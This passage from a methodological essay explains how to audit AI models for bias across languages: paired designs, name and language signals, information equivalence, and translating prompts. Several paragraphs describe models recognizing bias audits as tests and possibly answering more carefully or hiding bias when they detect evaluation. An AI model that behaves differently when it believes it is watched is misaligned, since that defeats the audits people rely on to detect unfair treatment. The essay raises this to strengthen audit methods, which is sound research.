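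Pairing reduces the standard error if the two outcomes in a pair tend to go together. In terms of shares, this means that "both" times "neither" exceeds the product of the two unequal outcomes. At the 300 jobs, 0.20 × 0.58 = 0.116 is far above 0.13 × 0.09 = 0.012. The following numbers of pairs would give a study a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level:

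| Pairs in which both versions get the same outcome | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 603 |
| 75% | 1,035 |
| 45% | 2,305 |

Separate samples would need at most 2,100 tests of each version, so they are the better choice in the bottom row. If callbacks are rare, separate samples can be better even when most pairs agree, because most pairs would agree by chance. With callback rates of 10% and 5%, they need only about 580 tests of each version.

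Lahey and Beasley warn that an employer who sees both applications may compare them directly, which probably reduces implicit bias, and that a set of similar applications can give a false picture of who is looking for work. A single application is also less likely to arouse suspicion. But pairs require fewer employers, which matters in a small market or in a study of medical schools. They also offer some protection if random assignment fails, because the researcher can still compare two outcomes at the same employer.

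Most of the arguments against matching do not apply to an assistant. The two versions of a request can go to separate conversations, where the model cannot compare them. Good test requests are also expensive to write and translate, so it makes sense to use each one in every language. Finally, the request usually has a strong influence on the reply. If half of the requests get warm replies 90% of the time in both languages, and the other half get them 10% of the time, 82% of pairs will agree, and a matched design will need about a third as many messages as separate samples.

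### Old and new problems with models

Audits of models avoid several problems of the early audits. There are no testers whose manner could influence the result, and nobody wastes time on fictitious applicants. A fresh conversation with no stored memory carries nothing over from earlier tests, so a researcher can repeat a test as often as the budget allows.

Results are harder to generalize from an audit of an assistant than from an audit of employers. A study of 108 companies averages over many decision-makers, but an audit of an assistant usually concerns one model with one set of instructions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave descriptions of patients in pain to 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in features such as whether the model reasoned before answering. They changed only the patient's race and sex,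 stated outright or suggested by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the share of responses that gave the white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Some of this range may come from differences in software and prompt format, but a result for one configuration is still a poor guide to another.

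Randomness in the replies also needs more attention than it did with employers. Audits of models often report how many answers change when the patient's race changes, but some of those answers would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of cases when researchers repeated an identical prompt. Young and Matthews therefore measured this "noise floor" for each model and compared the effects of race and sex with it. They also used the same sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, for both members of a pair. Sharing a seed probably helps less when the two replies are in different languages, because the model chooses among different words from the start.

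They also recommend using several names for each group, because with only one name a researcher cannot tell the effect of the group from the effect of that name. Similarly, a language audit would use several translations of each request.

A language model may recognize a request as a test, a problem with no real precedent. An employer might become suspicious of two similar résumés, but a model may have been trained on thousands of papers about bias tests and can often recognize their form. If it then answers more carefully than usual, the audit will not measure its ordinary behavior. In comparisons between languages, a model that recognized tests more readily in English than in Hindi could also produce a gap that no ordinary user would encounter.

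### Five models under audit

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined how much the design of an audit affects its result. They started from a benchmark by Martin Lukk in which models distributed charitable aid. The models favored claimants from minorities when rating appeals one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

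They sent 40,726 requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. For each of the three fields they combined 12 applications with 40 names, which signaled four racial groups and two genders, so every application appeared under every name. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. The groups to be ranked came in four types:

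| Type of group | What differs between the four applications |
|---|---|
| Transparent | Only the name, with one from each racial group |
| Irrelevant detail | Only a hobby or a neighborhood |
| Disguised | The quality of the application and the racial group |
| Placebo | The quality of the application, with all names from one group |

In the disguised groups, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. This made the effect of race measurable across many groups, though no single prompt looked like a test of it.

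The reversal did not appear. The main test, which the researchers had fixed before collecting data, compared how Black job applicants fared in ratings and in rankings, and the difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the advantage in the aid benchmark. The interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, barely excludes zero, but the estimate was positive for four of the five models, so a small advantage may well exist.

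A null result means little unless the study could have detected an effect. To check this, the researchers planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tried to recover them:

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

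The method clearly detects a disparity of 0.25 or more, but the disparities in dispute are smaller. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 3,000 requests to rank job applications, with 12,000 applications in all. This let them rule out a penalty for Black names greater than 0.052 ranking positions, which is less than the largest penalty in the aid benchmark, 0.067. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage. They also allowed ties, unlike earlier side-by-side audits, so part of the original reversal may have come from forcing models to rank equal candidates.

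**Position mattered about as much as race or gender.** Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender in the rankings was 0.049. The paper's title is based on this comparison, but the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more. If white names had always come first, their advantage from the top position would have looked like racial bias. The paired prompts of a language audit avoid this problem as long as each goes into its own conversation, but it returns if a labeller reads two replies side by side and tends to prefer the one it sees first.

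The models recognized obvious tests. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. The models identified every transparent group as a test of fairness when given a list of possible answers, and did so 89% of the time when answering in their own words. They also gave all four candidates the same rank in every transparent group, so the researchers could not infer the models' preferences from those groups.

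The design cannot show whether the models recognized the test and hid their bias or simply gave equal ranks to four nearly identical applications, which deserve equal ranks whether or not anyone is testing for bias. The models also tied every group in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and they described 89% of those groups as tests of fairness or bias too.

The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked about the purpose. With the list of answers, the models classified 70% of the disguised groups as fairness tests, but also 74% of the placebo groups, which contained no racial contrast. When the models answered in their own words, their answers mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised groups, 5% of the placebo groups, and none of the single applications. The list had evidently suggested the answer. Even answers to the open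 question are reports made afterward, which may differ from what influenced the model's decision. Still, these results favor sending one ordinary-looking request at a time, which is also how most people use an assistant.

**Unequal samples produced a false reversal.** To test whether the wording of the instructions mattered, the researchers repeated part of the hiring test with two paraphrases. They paired each application with only some of the names to save requests. With one paraphrase, Black applicants seemed to be at a disadvantage of 0.32 rating points (confidence interval −0.42 to −0.22). Taken alone, that interval would have looked like strong evidence of bias that depended on a few words in the prompt.

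The schedule for assigning names had been aligned with the list of applications, so some applications received mostly Black names and others mostly white ones. Under the original instructions, the applications that received Black names averaged 2.96 points and those that received white names 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the effect of the paraphrase fell to −0.01. In a new round that gave every application the same number of names from each group, the effect was 0.01.

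This is the same confounding that makes logs hard to interpret, and it arose in an experiment designed to prevent it. A language audit could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose reviewers reject some Hindi translations, mostly of long and emotional messages, and the researcher then compares the average for all Russian replies with that for the remaining Hindi ones. The Hindi set now contains fewer messages that call for warmth, so the assistant will look colder in Hindi. Dropping the Russian version of every rejected message restores the balance, but the result then covers only requests that reviewers accepted in both languages.

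## What a name or a language signals besides itself

Sending the same requests in every language removes differences in content, but a name or a language may still signal more than the researcher intended. An employer who sees a distinctively Black name may also picture a poor family, and a model that gets a message in Hindi may respond as if the writer lived in India. The researcher has then varied class along with race, or location along with language, even though only the name or the language differs between the texts.

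### Information equivalence

Political scientists have the same problem with surveys that describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, take their main example from research on why democracies rarely fight each other. Respondents read about a country that will soon have a nuclear bomb. Some read that it is a democracy and others that it is not, and all say whether they would support attacking it. But someone who reads "democracy" may imagine a rich European country that trades with the United States, and may oppose an attack for that reason.

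Let Z be the version of the text, 1 or 0, and let Bᵢ(Z) be what respondent i believes about the background features of the situation after reading that version. Background features are those that the detail under study does not itself affect, such as the continent the country is on. Information equivalence is the condition:

Bᵢ(1) = Bᵢ(0) for every respondent i

Random assignment guarantees an unbiased estimate of the effect of the text, but researchers can interpret that estimate as the effect of believing that the country is a democracy only if information equivalence holds. Otherwise, the two effects may even differ in sign.

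Dafoe and colleagues expected readers to fill in missing details from what they know about real countries. A reader who knows that democracies tend to be richer, for example, would imagine the democracy as richer, so the imagined countries should differ much as real democracies and dictatorships do. To check, they ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They asked 3,080 Americans about ten background features of the country, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. They asked about the situation ten years earlier so that respondents would not treat the features as results of democracy. With the basic text, the answers for all ten features differed between the two versions in the expected direction.

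The researchers also tried three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation did not concern a specific country had no visible benefit. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those and closely related features, but not on region, wealth, religion, race or oil. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the form of government. An officer shoots at an elected president. In one version the president dies and the army takes power, and in the other the president survives. In every design, respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, so in this case the leak did not change the conclusion.

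For a language audit, the practical remedy is to state the background facts in the prompt. The prompt could instead say that a coin toss decided between Hindi and English, but hardly anyone would write that, and a model might well recognize it as a test.

### Names that suggest class

The names in hiring audits fail the same condition. *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (Fryer and Levitt, 2003) uses records of more than 16 million births in California between 1961 and 2000. By the end of the period, over 40% of Black girls received a name that no white girl born in the state that year had. Among Black people born in the last two decades of the data, a distinctive name strongly signaled socioeconomic status, and it predicted family background even after controlling for the kind of information a résumé contains. An employer who calls back fewer applicants with such names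 may therefore be reacting to race, expected family background, or both.

Choosing better names is difficult because the names that signal race most clearly also signal class. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) compares the names DaQuan and Jabari in New York. About 92% of the children with each name had Black mothers, but 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis also asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. They identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time if the name was typical of the least educated mothers, and 59.5% if it was typical of the most educated. Researchers who pick names that nearly everyone recognizes as Black will therefore tend to pick ones that suggest little education, while those who avoid such names will signal race less clearly and may underestimate discrimination.

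The class signal's effect on decisions is less clear. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their résumé study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* But in five surveys with 11,530 respondents, people associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower income and a lower social class (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022, *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*). Stating the person's education did not remove the difference between Black and white names, though an Ivy League degree made it much smaller.

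People may not act on their impressions, however. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, looked more directly at behavior with an audit of US state legislators. Reply rates varied with the class a name suggested, even among names from the same racial group. This suggests that class mattered, though those names may have differed in other ways too.

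### One speaker in two languages

Researchers have run audits with language itself as the signal. In 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues played recordings of four bilingual men to English- and French-Canadian students in the Montreal area. Each man spoke once in English and once in French, and the students judged what kind of person they were hearing. Both groups tended to rate the speakers more favorably in English. *Judging Personality from Language Usage* describes this "matched-guise" method, in which the researcher never plays a speaker's two recordings one after the other and lets listeners believe every voice belongs to a different person. Because the same man made both recordings, his character cannot explain a difference between their ratings, though he may sound more confident in one language than in the other.

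Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, applied a similar idea to housing. One caller used several dialects of American English to ask landlords about apartments by telephone. Landlords discriminated based on the call alone. In another experiment, listeners could identify a dialect from the single word "hello", so a landlord may have formed an impression before hearing what the caller wanted.

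In both studies, people responded to a speaker they had imagined. But a listener may also dislike the sound of a language, whereas a landlord has little reason to care about pronunciation except as a clue to who is calling. Similarly, a model that replies differently in Hindi may be responding to the language itself or to what it suggests about the user.

### What a model can infer from the language of a prompt

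The most obvious thing to infer from a message's language is the user's country, and some languages are stronger evidence of it than others. Suppose that of every 1,000 messages to an assistant, 600 are in English and 16 are in Hindi, and that 45 of the English messages and 15 of the Hindi ones come from India. A Hindi message then has a 94% chance (15/16) of coming from India, and an English one has a 7.5% chance (45/600). Japanese is almost as strong evidence of a single country, while a message in Spanish or Arabic could come from many.

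Country in turn suggests which law applies. Someone who asks in Hindi how to get a divorce is probably asking about Indian law, where the rules depend partly on the couple's religion. Language can hint at religion too. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary but use different scripts, and a model may associate Hindi with Hindus and Urdu with Muslims.

Grammar can also reveal the writer's gender and degree of formality, as verb endings and pronouns do in Hindi. Russian past-tense verbs show gender too.

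A researcher can adapt the placebo test to find out which of these inferences a model makes. In a separate conversation, the researcher shows the model each version of a request and asks it to guess where the writer lives, or the writer's gender or religion. If the answers differ between the Hindi and English versions, information equivalence fails.

The test cannot show whether the model uses the inference. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames. Seven rated people with elite surnames significantly more likely to have high status than people with common ones, by up to 62 percentage points. The same eight models then scored applications identical except for the surname. For five of them, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was reliably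 smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. Models with stronger associations did not show reliably larger effects on scores (r = 0.20), though eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated. The applications also contained plenty of relevant evidence. A short request for personal advice contains much less, so a guess about the writer could matter more.

### Two effects with different remedies

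Suppose a model praises a business plan more in Hindi than in English. It may have inferred that the founder lives in India and adjusted its advice to what it associates with Indians. Or it may have learned to write more warmly in Hindi, wherever the founder lives. Both are model effects, because the request and the user are the same in both languages.

As with perceptions of race, whether such inferences count as part of the effect depends on the question. *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, an earlier draft of work by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015), distinguishes the effect of believing that a country is a democracy from the effect of calling it one, which also includes the effect of everything else readers infer from the word. Someone who wants to know whether writing in Hindi gets a founder a more lenient verdict should include the inferences, but a developer who wants to change the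 verdict also needs to know which mechanism produced it.

If the cause is the model's guess about location, the user can correct it by naming the place, and the developer can train the model to ask or to state its assumption. This would help a Hindi speaker in Toronto who asks about a lease and gets Indian law. Removing the guess would make some replies worse, because it is still useful to someone in Delhi. But when the model judges a business plan, the developer may want it to ignore the founder's nationality.

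If the cause is the language itself, mentioning Toronto will not help. The developer would have to change how the model writes in Hindi, perhaps by training it on more blunt, expert feedback in that language.

### Varying language and country separately

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) is an audit that tried to separate the two causes. Jeripity Venkata wrote ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave elderly parents for a job abroad, and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four conditions: in English or in the main language of a country, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, favoring family and community) to 5 (strongly individualist).

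The English prompt without a country averaged 4.23. The other conditions averaged as follows:

| Country and language | Local language, no country | English, country stated | Local language, country stated | Effect of the local language once the country is stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 | −0.12 |
| China, Mandarin | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| Japan, Japanese | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 | +0.13 |
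| South Korea, Korean | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 | +0.10 |
| Russia, Russian | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 | +0.15 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 | +0.02 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 | +0.25 |
| Germany, German | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| Nigeria, English | 4.17 | 3.78 | 3.77 | −0.01 |

Writing in Hindi lowered the score by 1.08, far more than any other language did. Stating "I am from India" in English lowered it by a similar 1.18. Once the prompt named India, switching to Hindi lowered it by only another 0.12. This pattern would be expected if Hindi mattered mainly because it implied India. The Spanish figures also fit, since Spanish alone does not point to Mexico. Mandarin fits less well, because it suggests China quite strongly but lowered the score by only 0.28, whereas naming China lowered it by 0.73. Either the models often fail to infer the country from the language,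 or an explicit statement influences them more than an inference does.

When the country was stated, using the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist (p = 0.017) and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). Neither result meets the strict threshold of 0.0167 used for three tests. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country, but its estimated language effect was 0.09 points (p = 0.097), about two thirds the size of Gemini's. The data are too sparse to distinguish a small effect from none.

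The judges' instructions named the user's country even when the prompt did not, and a judge who knows that a user is Indian may score the same advice differently. The Nigerian results provide a partial check. When no country was stated, the Nigerian prompts were the same English texts as the baseline, but they scored 4.17 instead of 4.23. This suggests that telling the judges the country had a small effect, though the effect could be larger for India.

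The study also used only ten dilemmas, and the translations came from Google Translate with no human check. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that some of the language effect could come from a more formal register in the translated prompts. The study also did not vary the language of the reply separately from that of the prompt. If the models answered in the language of the prompt, as assistants usually do, the comparison mixes the effect of reading Hindi with the effect of writing it.

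The audit's headline result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the values the World Values Survey recorded in the users' countries. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons between conditions, because it treats a point on the judges' scale as equal to a point on the survey's. The survey scale is also doubtful. Several countries have averages at the very end of it, which Jeripity Venkata describes as the end of the range of possible answers, so those averages would require every respondent in those countries to have given the same extreme answer.

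### The assistant's default state in 31 languages

Researchers can also study the effect of language by examining a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They can look for directions among the activations that correspond to particular behavior. One such direction, the "assistant axis," points from the model's average state while it plays a character, such as a soldier or an alien, to its default state with no assigned role.

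Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured this axis in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model. They used the same 50 questions in each language, so differences between user populations cannot explain the results. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two separate measurements of the English axis had a similarity of 0.97, and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.89, so random error probably doesn't explain the low figure for Swahili.

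The model's default state was also farther from the assistant end of the English axis, and closer to role-playing, in languages with less web text (rank correlation 0.83). Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same trend. Among non-English languages, Chinese had the default state closest to the assistant end, but its axis was the least like the English one among languages with a lot of web text.

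Uneven training explains this trend more easily than the model's guesses about the user do. If the model were only adapting to the user's supposed culture, there would be no obvious reason for the size of the change to follow the amount of web text. But languages with little web text are also mostly spoken in poorer countries, so the correlation does not rule out such guesses. The activations come from the replies, so they reflect the language the model writes as well as the one it reads. Nobody checked the translations by hand. The study supports the idea that language can change the model's general state, but it does not explain why a reply in Hindi is warmer than one in Russian, because a position on this axis is not a measure of warmth.

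### A crossed design

An audit can separate more of these influences by varying three things independently: the language of the prompt, the user's stated location, and the language in which the user asks for the reply. With Hindi and English, and with India, the United States or no location, each request has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions. Each version goes into a fresh conversation. Suppose the rates of warm replies are:

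| Prompt language | Stated location | Reply in Hindi | Reply in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | None | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Hindi | India | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hindi | United States | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| English | None | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| English | India | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| English | United States | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Most users write and read in one language and do not say where they live. For them the gap is 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. The other comparisons divide it up:

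| Comparison | Difference | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi or English reply, same prompt and location | 0.10 | The effect of the language the model writes in |
| Hindi or English prompt, same reply language, no location | 0.08 | The effect of the language the model reads, including any guess about location |
| Hindi or English prompt, same reply language and stated location | 0.02 | The effect of the language the model reads, apart from location |
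| India or United States, same languages | 0.08 | The effect of the stated location |

Stating the location reduces the effect of the prompt's language from 0.08 to 0.02, so the estimated effect of inferred location is 0.06. The gap of 0.18 therefore consists of 0.10 from the reply language, 0.06 from inferred location and 0.02 from everything else about the prompt's language, such as its formality or its hints about gender and religion. A researcher could also separate these other features by stating them in some versions, but each added feature multiplies the number of versions.

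The estimate of 0.06 is less certain than the others. It is a difference between two differences, so it needs about twice as many requests for the same precision if the four rates vary independently. It also assumes that the sentence about location changes only the model's inference about location. Someone who writes in Hindi and lives in the United States is probably an immigrant, and someone who writes in English from India may be unusually well educated. The sentence added to control for location can therefore signal other traits. A partial check is to compare the effect of prompt language among users in India and users in the United States. The effect is 0.02 in both countries here, but a large difference would suggest that the unusual combinations of language and location carry information of their own.

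Asking for a reply in another language is unusual too, and may suggest that the user is a translator or a language learner. The researcher should also send the ordinary Hindi and English messages with no instruction about the reply language. If the gap between those Hindi and English messages is far from 0.18, the instruction is affecting the replies.

The comparisons also rely on the labeller to different degrees. When only the prompt's language or the location changes, the labeller compares replies written in the same language. To estimate the 0.10 for the reply language, it has to score Hindi and English replies by the same standard. Scoring Hindi replies too generously could account for the whole 0.10.

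## Building paired prompts across languages

A difference between replies in Hindi and Russian is a model effect only if the two prompts contain the same request. Studies of assistants often machine-translate English prompts. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o to translate 1,200 English prompts into six languages, then translated a sample back into English and compared it with the originals. Organizations that run surveys in many countries have worked on this problem for decades and use more careful methods. Their procedure, adapted to assistants, is to sample kinds of request, choose source prompts, translate them, adapt them to each language, check them, freeze the wording and run the test.

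### Same words, same request or same social act

Suppose an English-speaking founder writes, "Be brutally honest. Is my plan any good?" A literal Hindi translation would keep the same words, even if "brutally" sounds strange or cruel next to "honest" in Hindi. A freer translation would ask for the same candid verdict in words a Hindi speaker might choose. A third translation could aim for the same social act. If this much bluntness toward a stranger were ordinary in English but rude in Hindi, the translator would soften the Hindi until it was equally ordinary.

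The U.S. Census Bureau draws a similar distinction in its translation guideline, which calls for semantic, conceptual and normative equivalence. Roughly, a translated question should mean the same thing, refer to an idea that exists in both cultures, and fit the norms of its readers.

For the two founders, matching the request is usually the right choice, because the aim is to learn whether the same plan and question get the same verdict in both languages. Matching the words instead tests how the model handles text that few Hindi speakers would send. Matching the social act requires someone to judge what counts as ordinary politeness in each language, so the result depends partly on that judgment. A researcher who is unsure can send some of the requests at all three levels and see whether the gap between languages changes.

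### Sampling requests and choosing sources

The researcher first defines the requests that the result should cover, such as all requests for personal or business advice, and lists the kinds that occur. A deployment log or a company's published usage figures can show how common each kind is. The researcher then draws real requests at random within each kind, or asks writers to compose requests from short descriptions of a situation. Prompts that researchers invent themselves tend to be tidy dilemmas, and there is no way to tell which population of requests they represent.

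Source prompts should come from every language in the comparison. If they all start in English, the audit covers only what English speakers ask about. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 29 models on an English knowledge test machine-translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages, and on tests written in those languages. The translated and local tests ranked the models similarly when the local test covered school and professional subjects (rank correlation up to 0.89), but less so when it asked about Swedish people and events (0.51). The Swedish test was also the only one with open-ended answers, which may explain part of the drop. The study ranked models rather than comparing languages, but it suggests that translated prompts can represent shared subjects, such as a business plan, better than they represent local subjects, such as an Indian entrance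 exam.

Translated text also differs in style from text originally written in the same language, a difference linguists call translationese. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on features such as sentence length, function words and part-of-speech sequences. The classifiers distinguished translations from originals with more than 99% accuracy on European Parliament proceedings in German, Spanish, Greek and English, and with 87.5% accuracy on Pashto encyclopedia text. The parliamentary passages were about 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a four-sentence prompt would contain much less evidence of translation. Still, the differences are systematic, and a model could respond to them.

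Using sources from several languages lets a researcher measure that response. Let L be the effect on warmth of writing in Hindi instead of Russian, and t the effect of a prompt being a translation. If a request was first written in Hindi, only the Russian version is a translation, so the gap is L − t. If it was first written in Russian, the gap is L + t. For requests that began in English, both versions are translations and t cancels out. With L = 0.20 and t = −0.06, the gaps are:

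| Original language of the request | Hindi prompt | Russian prompt | Gap in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Original | Translation | 0.26 |
| Russian | Translation | Original | 0.14 |
| English | Translation | Translation | 0.20 |

L is the average of the gaps in the Russian and Hindi rows, and t is half the difference between them (Russian minus Hindi). This assumes that translation has the same effect in both languages, and that requests from both origins would otherwise show the same gap. The English row is a partial check, because its gap should equal the average of the other two if these assumptions hold.

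A study with only English sources can therefore compare Hindi with Russian reasonably well, but when it compares Hindi with English, it is always comparing a translation with an original. In *CulturALL* (2026), the questions were written in local languages and then translated into English. A model's accuracy was 36.4% on the English translations, 8.08% lower than on the originals. The researchers suspect that translation lost some of the cultural context, but the change of language could also have lowered accuracy, and they cannot separate the two causes without questions translated in the other direction. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) tested models on 50 translated questions and 50 different native ones in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, so a difference in scores could also come from the questions' subjects.

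Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, built a symmetrical set of 196 texts by taking the plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries and machine-translating it into the languages of the other 13. People in each country wrote the moral of each story. Two readers' morals were about as similar when the readers had seen a translation as when they had seen the original. This suggests that translation preserved the meaning, but two texts can convey the same moral and still differ in politeness.

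### Translating as a team

Large international surveys use a method called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). As Behr et al. (2020) explain in *Documenting Survey Translation*, two translators work independently and then meet a reviewer to reconcile their drafts. An adjudicator makes the final decisions, and the team tests the translation on members of the target population and documents the process. Having two drafts is useful because translators tend to disagree where the source is ambiguous. Auditors should keep both drafts so that they can later use the second to check how much the results depend on the translator.

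A single expert can also apply good standards. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026), a professional fluent in six languages translated 12 English prompts, aiming for the same meaning, a natural style, a consistent level of formality and a similar number of content words. But one person's habits then affect every prompt in a language, and there is no second translator's version to compare against to detect them.

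The European Social Survey starts from a questionnaire in British English, so the versions in other languages have to follow the English wording. Decentering, which Oswald Werner and Donald Campbell proposed in 1970, allows translators to change the source too. If a phrase has no natural counterpart in Hindi, the team rewrites the English and translates again, until every version reads naturally. The survey has tried a milder form of this. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes how teams in Switzerland and Poland translated a draft questionnaire into French and Polish so that their difficulties could inform the final English version. In an audit, decentering makes prompts less like real messages, because removing whatever is hard to translate also removes local detail.

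Under the International Test Commission's guidelines for adapting psychological and educational tests, test developers should support a claim that language versions are equivalent with data from people's answers, as well as expert judgment of the wording. For an audit, this means comparing the assistant's replies to different translations of the same request.

### One business plan in three languages

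Anthropic's example of a founder asking for feedback shows how many decisions even a short prompt requires. Suppose the English source reads: "I've saved $15,000 to open a phone repair shop, and the rent is $2,500 a month. I expect ten customers a day from the first week. Tell me honestly what you think." The plan has deliberate weaknesses. The savings would cover six months' rent and nothing else, and ten customers a day is optimistic for a new shop.

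Money is the most obvious difficulty. Converted at the exchange rate, the savings would buy much more in most Indian towns than in an American one, so the Hindi-speaking founder would seem better off. Amounts typical of each country would be more realistic, but someone would have to decide what is typical, and the plans would no longer be the same. The team can avoid both problems by decentering the source, with a line such as "My savings will cover six months' rent." This keeps the ratio that matters most for the verdict but omits figures that a real founder would probably include.

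"Expect" is a subtler problem because the usual Hindi word, *ummeed*, can mean hope or expectation, while a natural Russian choice, *rasschityvayu*, is closer to "I'm counting on". A founder who hopes for ten customers might get gentler advice than one who is counting on them. All three languages have a plain phrase for "by my estimate", so the team uses that instead.

"Tell me" forces a Hindi writer to choose among *bataiye*, *batao* and *bata*, in order of increasing familiarity, and a Russian writer between *skazhite* and *skazhi*. "I need an honest opinion" avoids the choice in both languages. Gender is also avoidable. A Russian founder who writes "I've saved" has to use *nakopil* or *nakopila*, but "my savings will cover" has no such ending. In Hindi, *mujhe dukaan kholni hai* means roughly "I need to open a shop", and its verb agrees with the shop instead of the founder. The adapted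 prompts are:

| Language | Prompt |
|---|---|
| English | I want to open a phone repair shop. My savings will cover six months' rent. By my estimate, ten customers a day will come from the first week. I need an honest opinion of this plan. |
| Hindi | मुझे फ़ोन रिपेयर की दुकान खोलनी है। मेरी बचत से छह महीने का किराया निकल जाएगा। मेरे हिसाब से पहले हफ़्ते से रोज़ दस ग्राहक आएँगे। मुझे इस प्लान पर ईमानदार राय चाहिए। |
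| Russian | Хочу открыть мастерскую по ремонту телефонов. Накоплений хватит на шесть месяцев аренды. По моим расчётам, с первой недели будет приходить десять клиентов в день. Мне нужно честное мнение об этом плане. |

Each decision holds something equal and gives something else up:

| Feature | Decision | Held equal | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | No direct address | No pronoun or verb ending shows how familiar the writer wants to be | Messages that say "you", as many real ones do |
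| Gender | Constructions that hide it | The model gets no grammatical clue to the writer's gender | A shade of meaning, since the Hindi is closer to "need to open" than "want to open" |
| Currency | Savings stated in months of rent | The founder's position relative to the rent | Exact amounts, which a model could use to check the plan |
| Names | None | No hints of class, religion or region | Requests that would normally include a name |
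| Local law | No place and no legal question | The facts in the text | Control over which country the model assumes |
| Length | The same four sentences | The amount of information | Equal word counts (36 in English, 33 in Hindi, 31 in Russian) and the length typical of each language |

Some requests don't allow a neutral choice. A question about a lease, for example, needs a location. Setting every version in Delhi keeps the law the same, but few people ask about Delhi leases in Russian. Using Delhi, Kazan and Chicago makes each version realistic, but the advice may then correctly differ because the laws do. Family terms can also force a choice. If the founder's money came from an uncle, the Hindi version would normally specify whether he was on the mother's or the father's side. In such cases the team can write several versions and report the results for each. It can also test formality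 this way, by adding an *aap* version and a *tum* version to the neutral one.

### Checking the translations

Software can catch crude translation errors. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had a model translate 419 test items, each an instruction with two answers, into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. A program flagged 19 items because a text had become much shorter or its numbers had changed. A person still has to check the flagged items, since a changed number may be a legitimate unit conversion.

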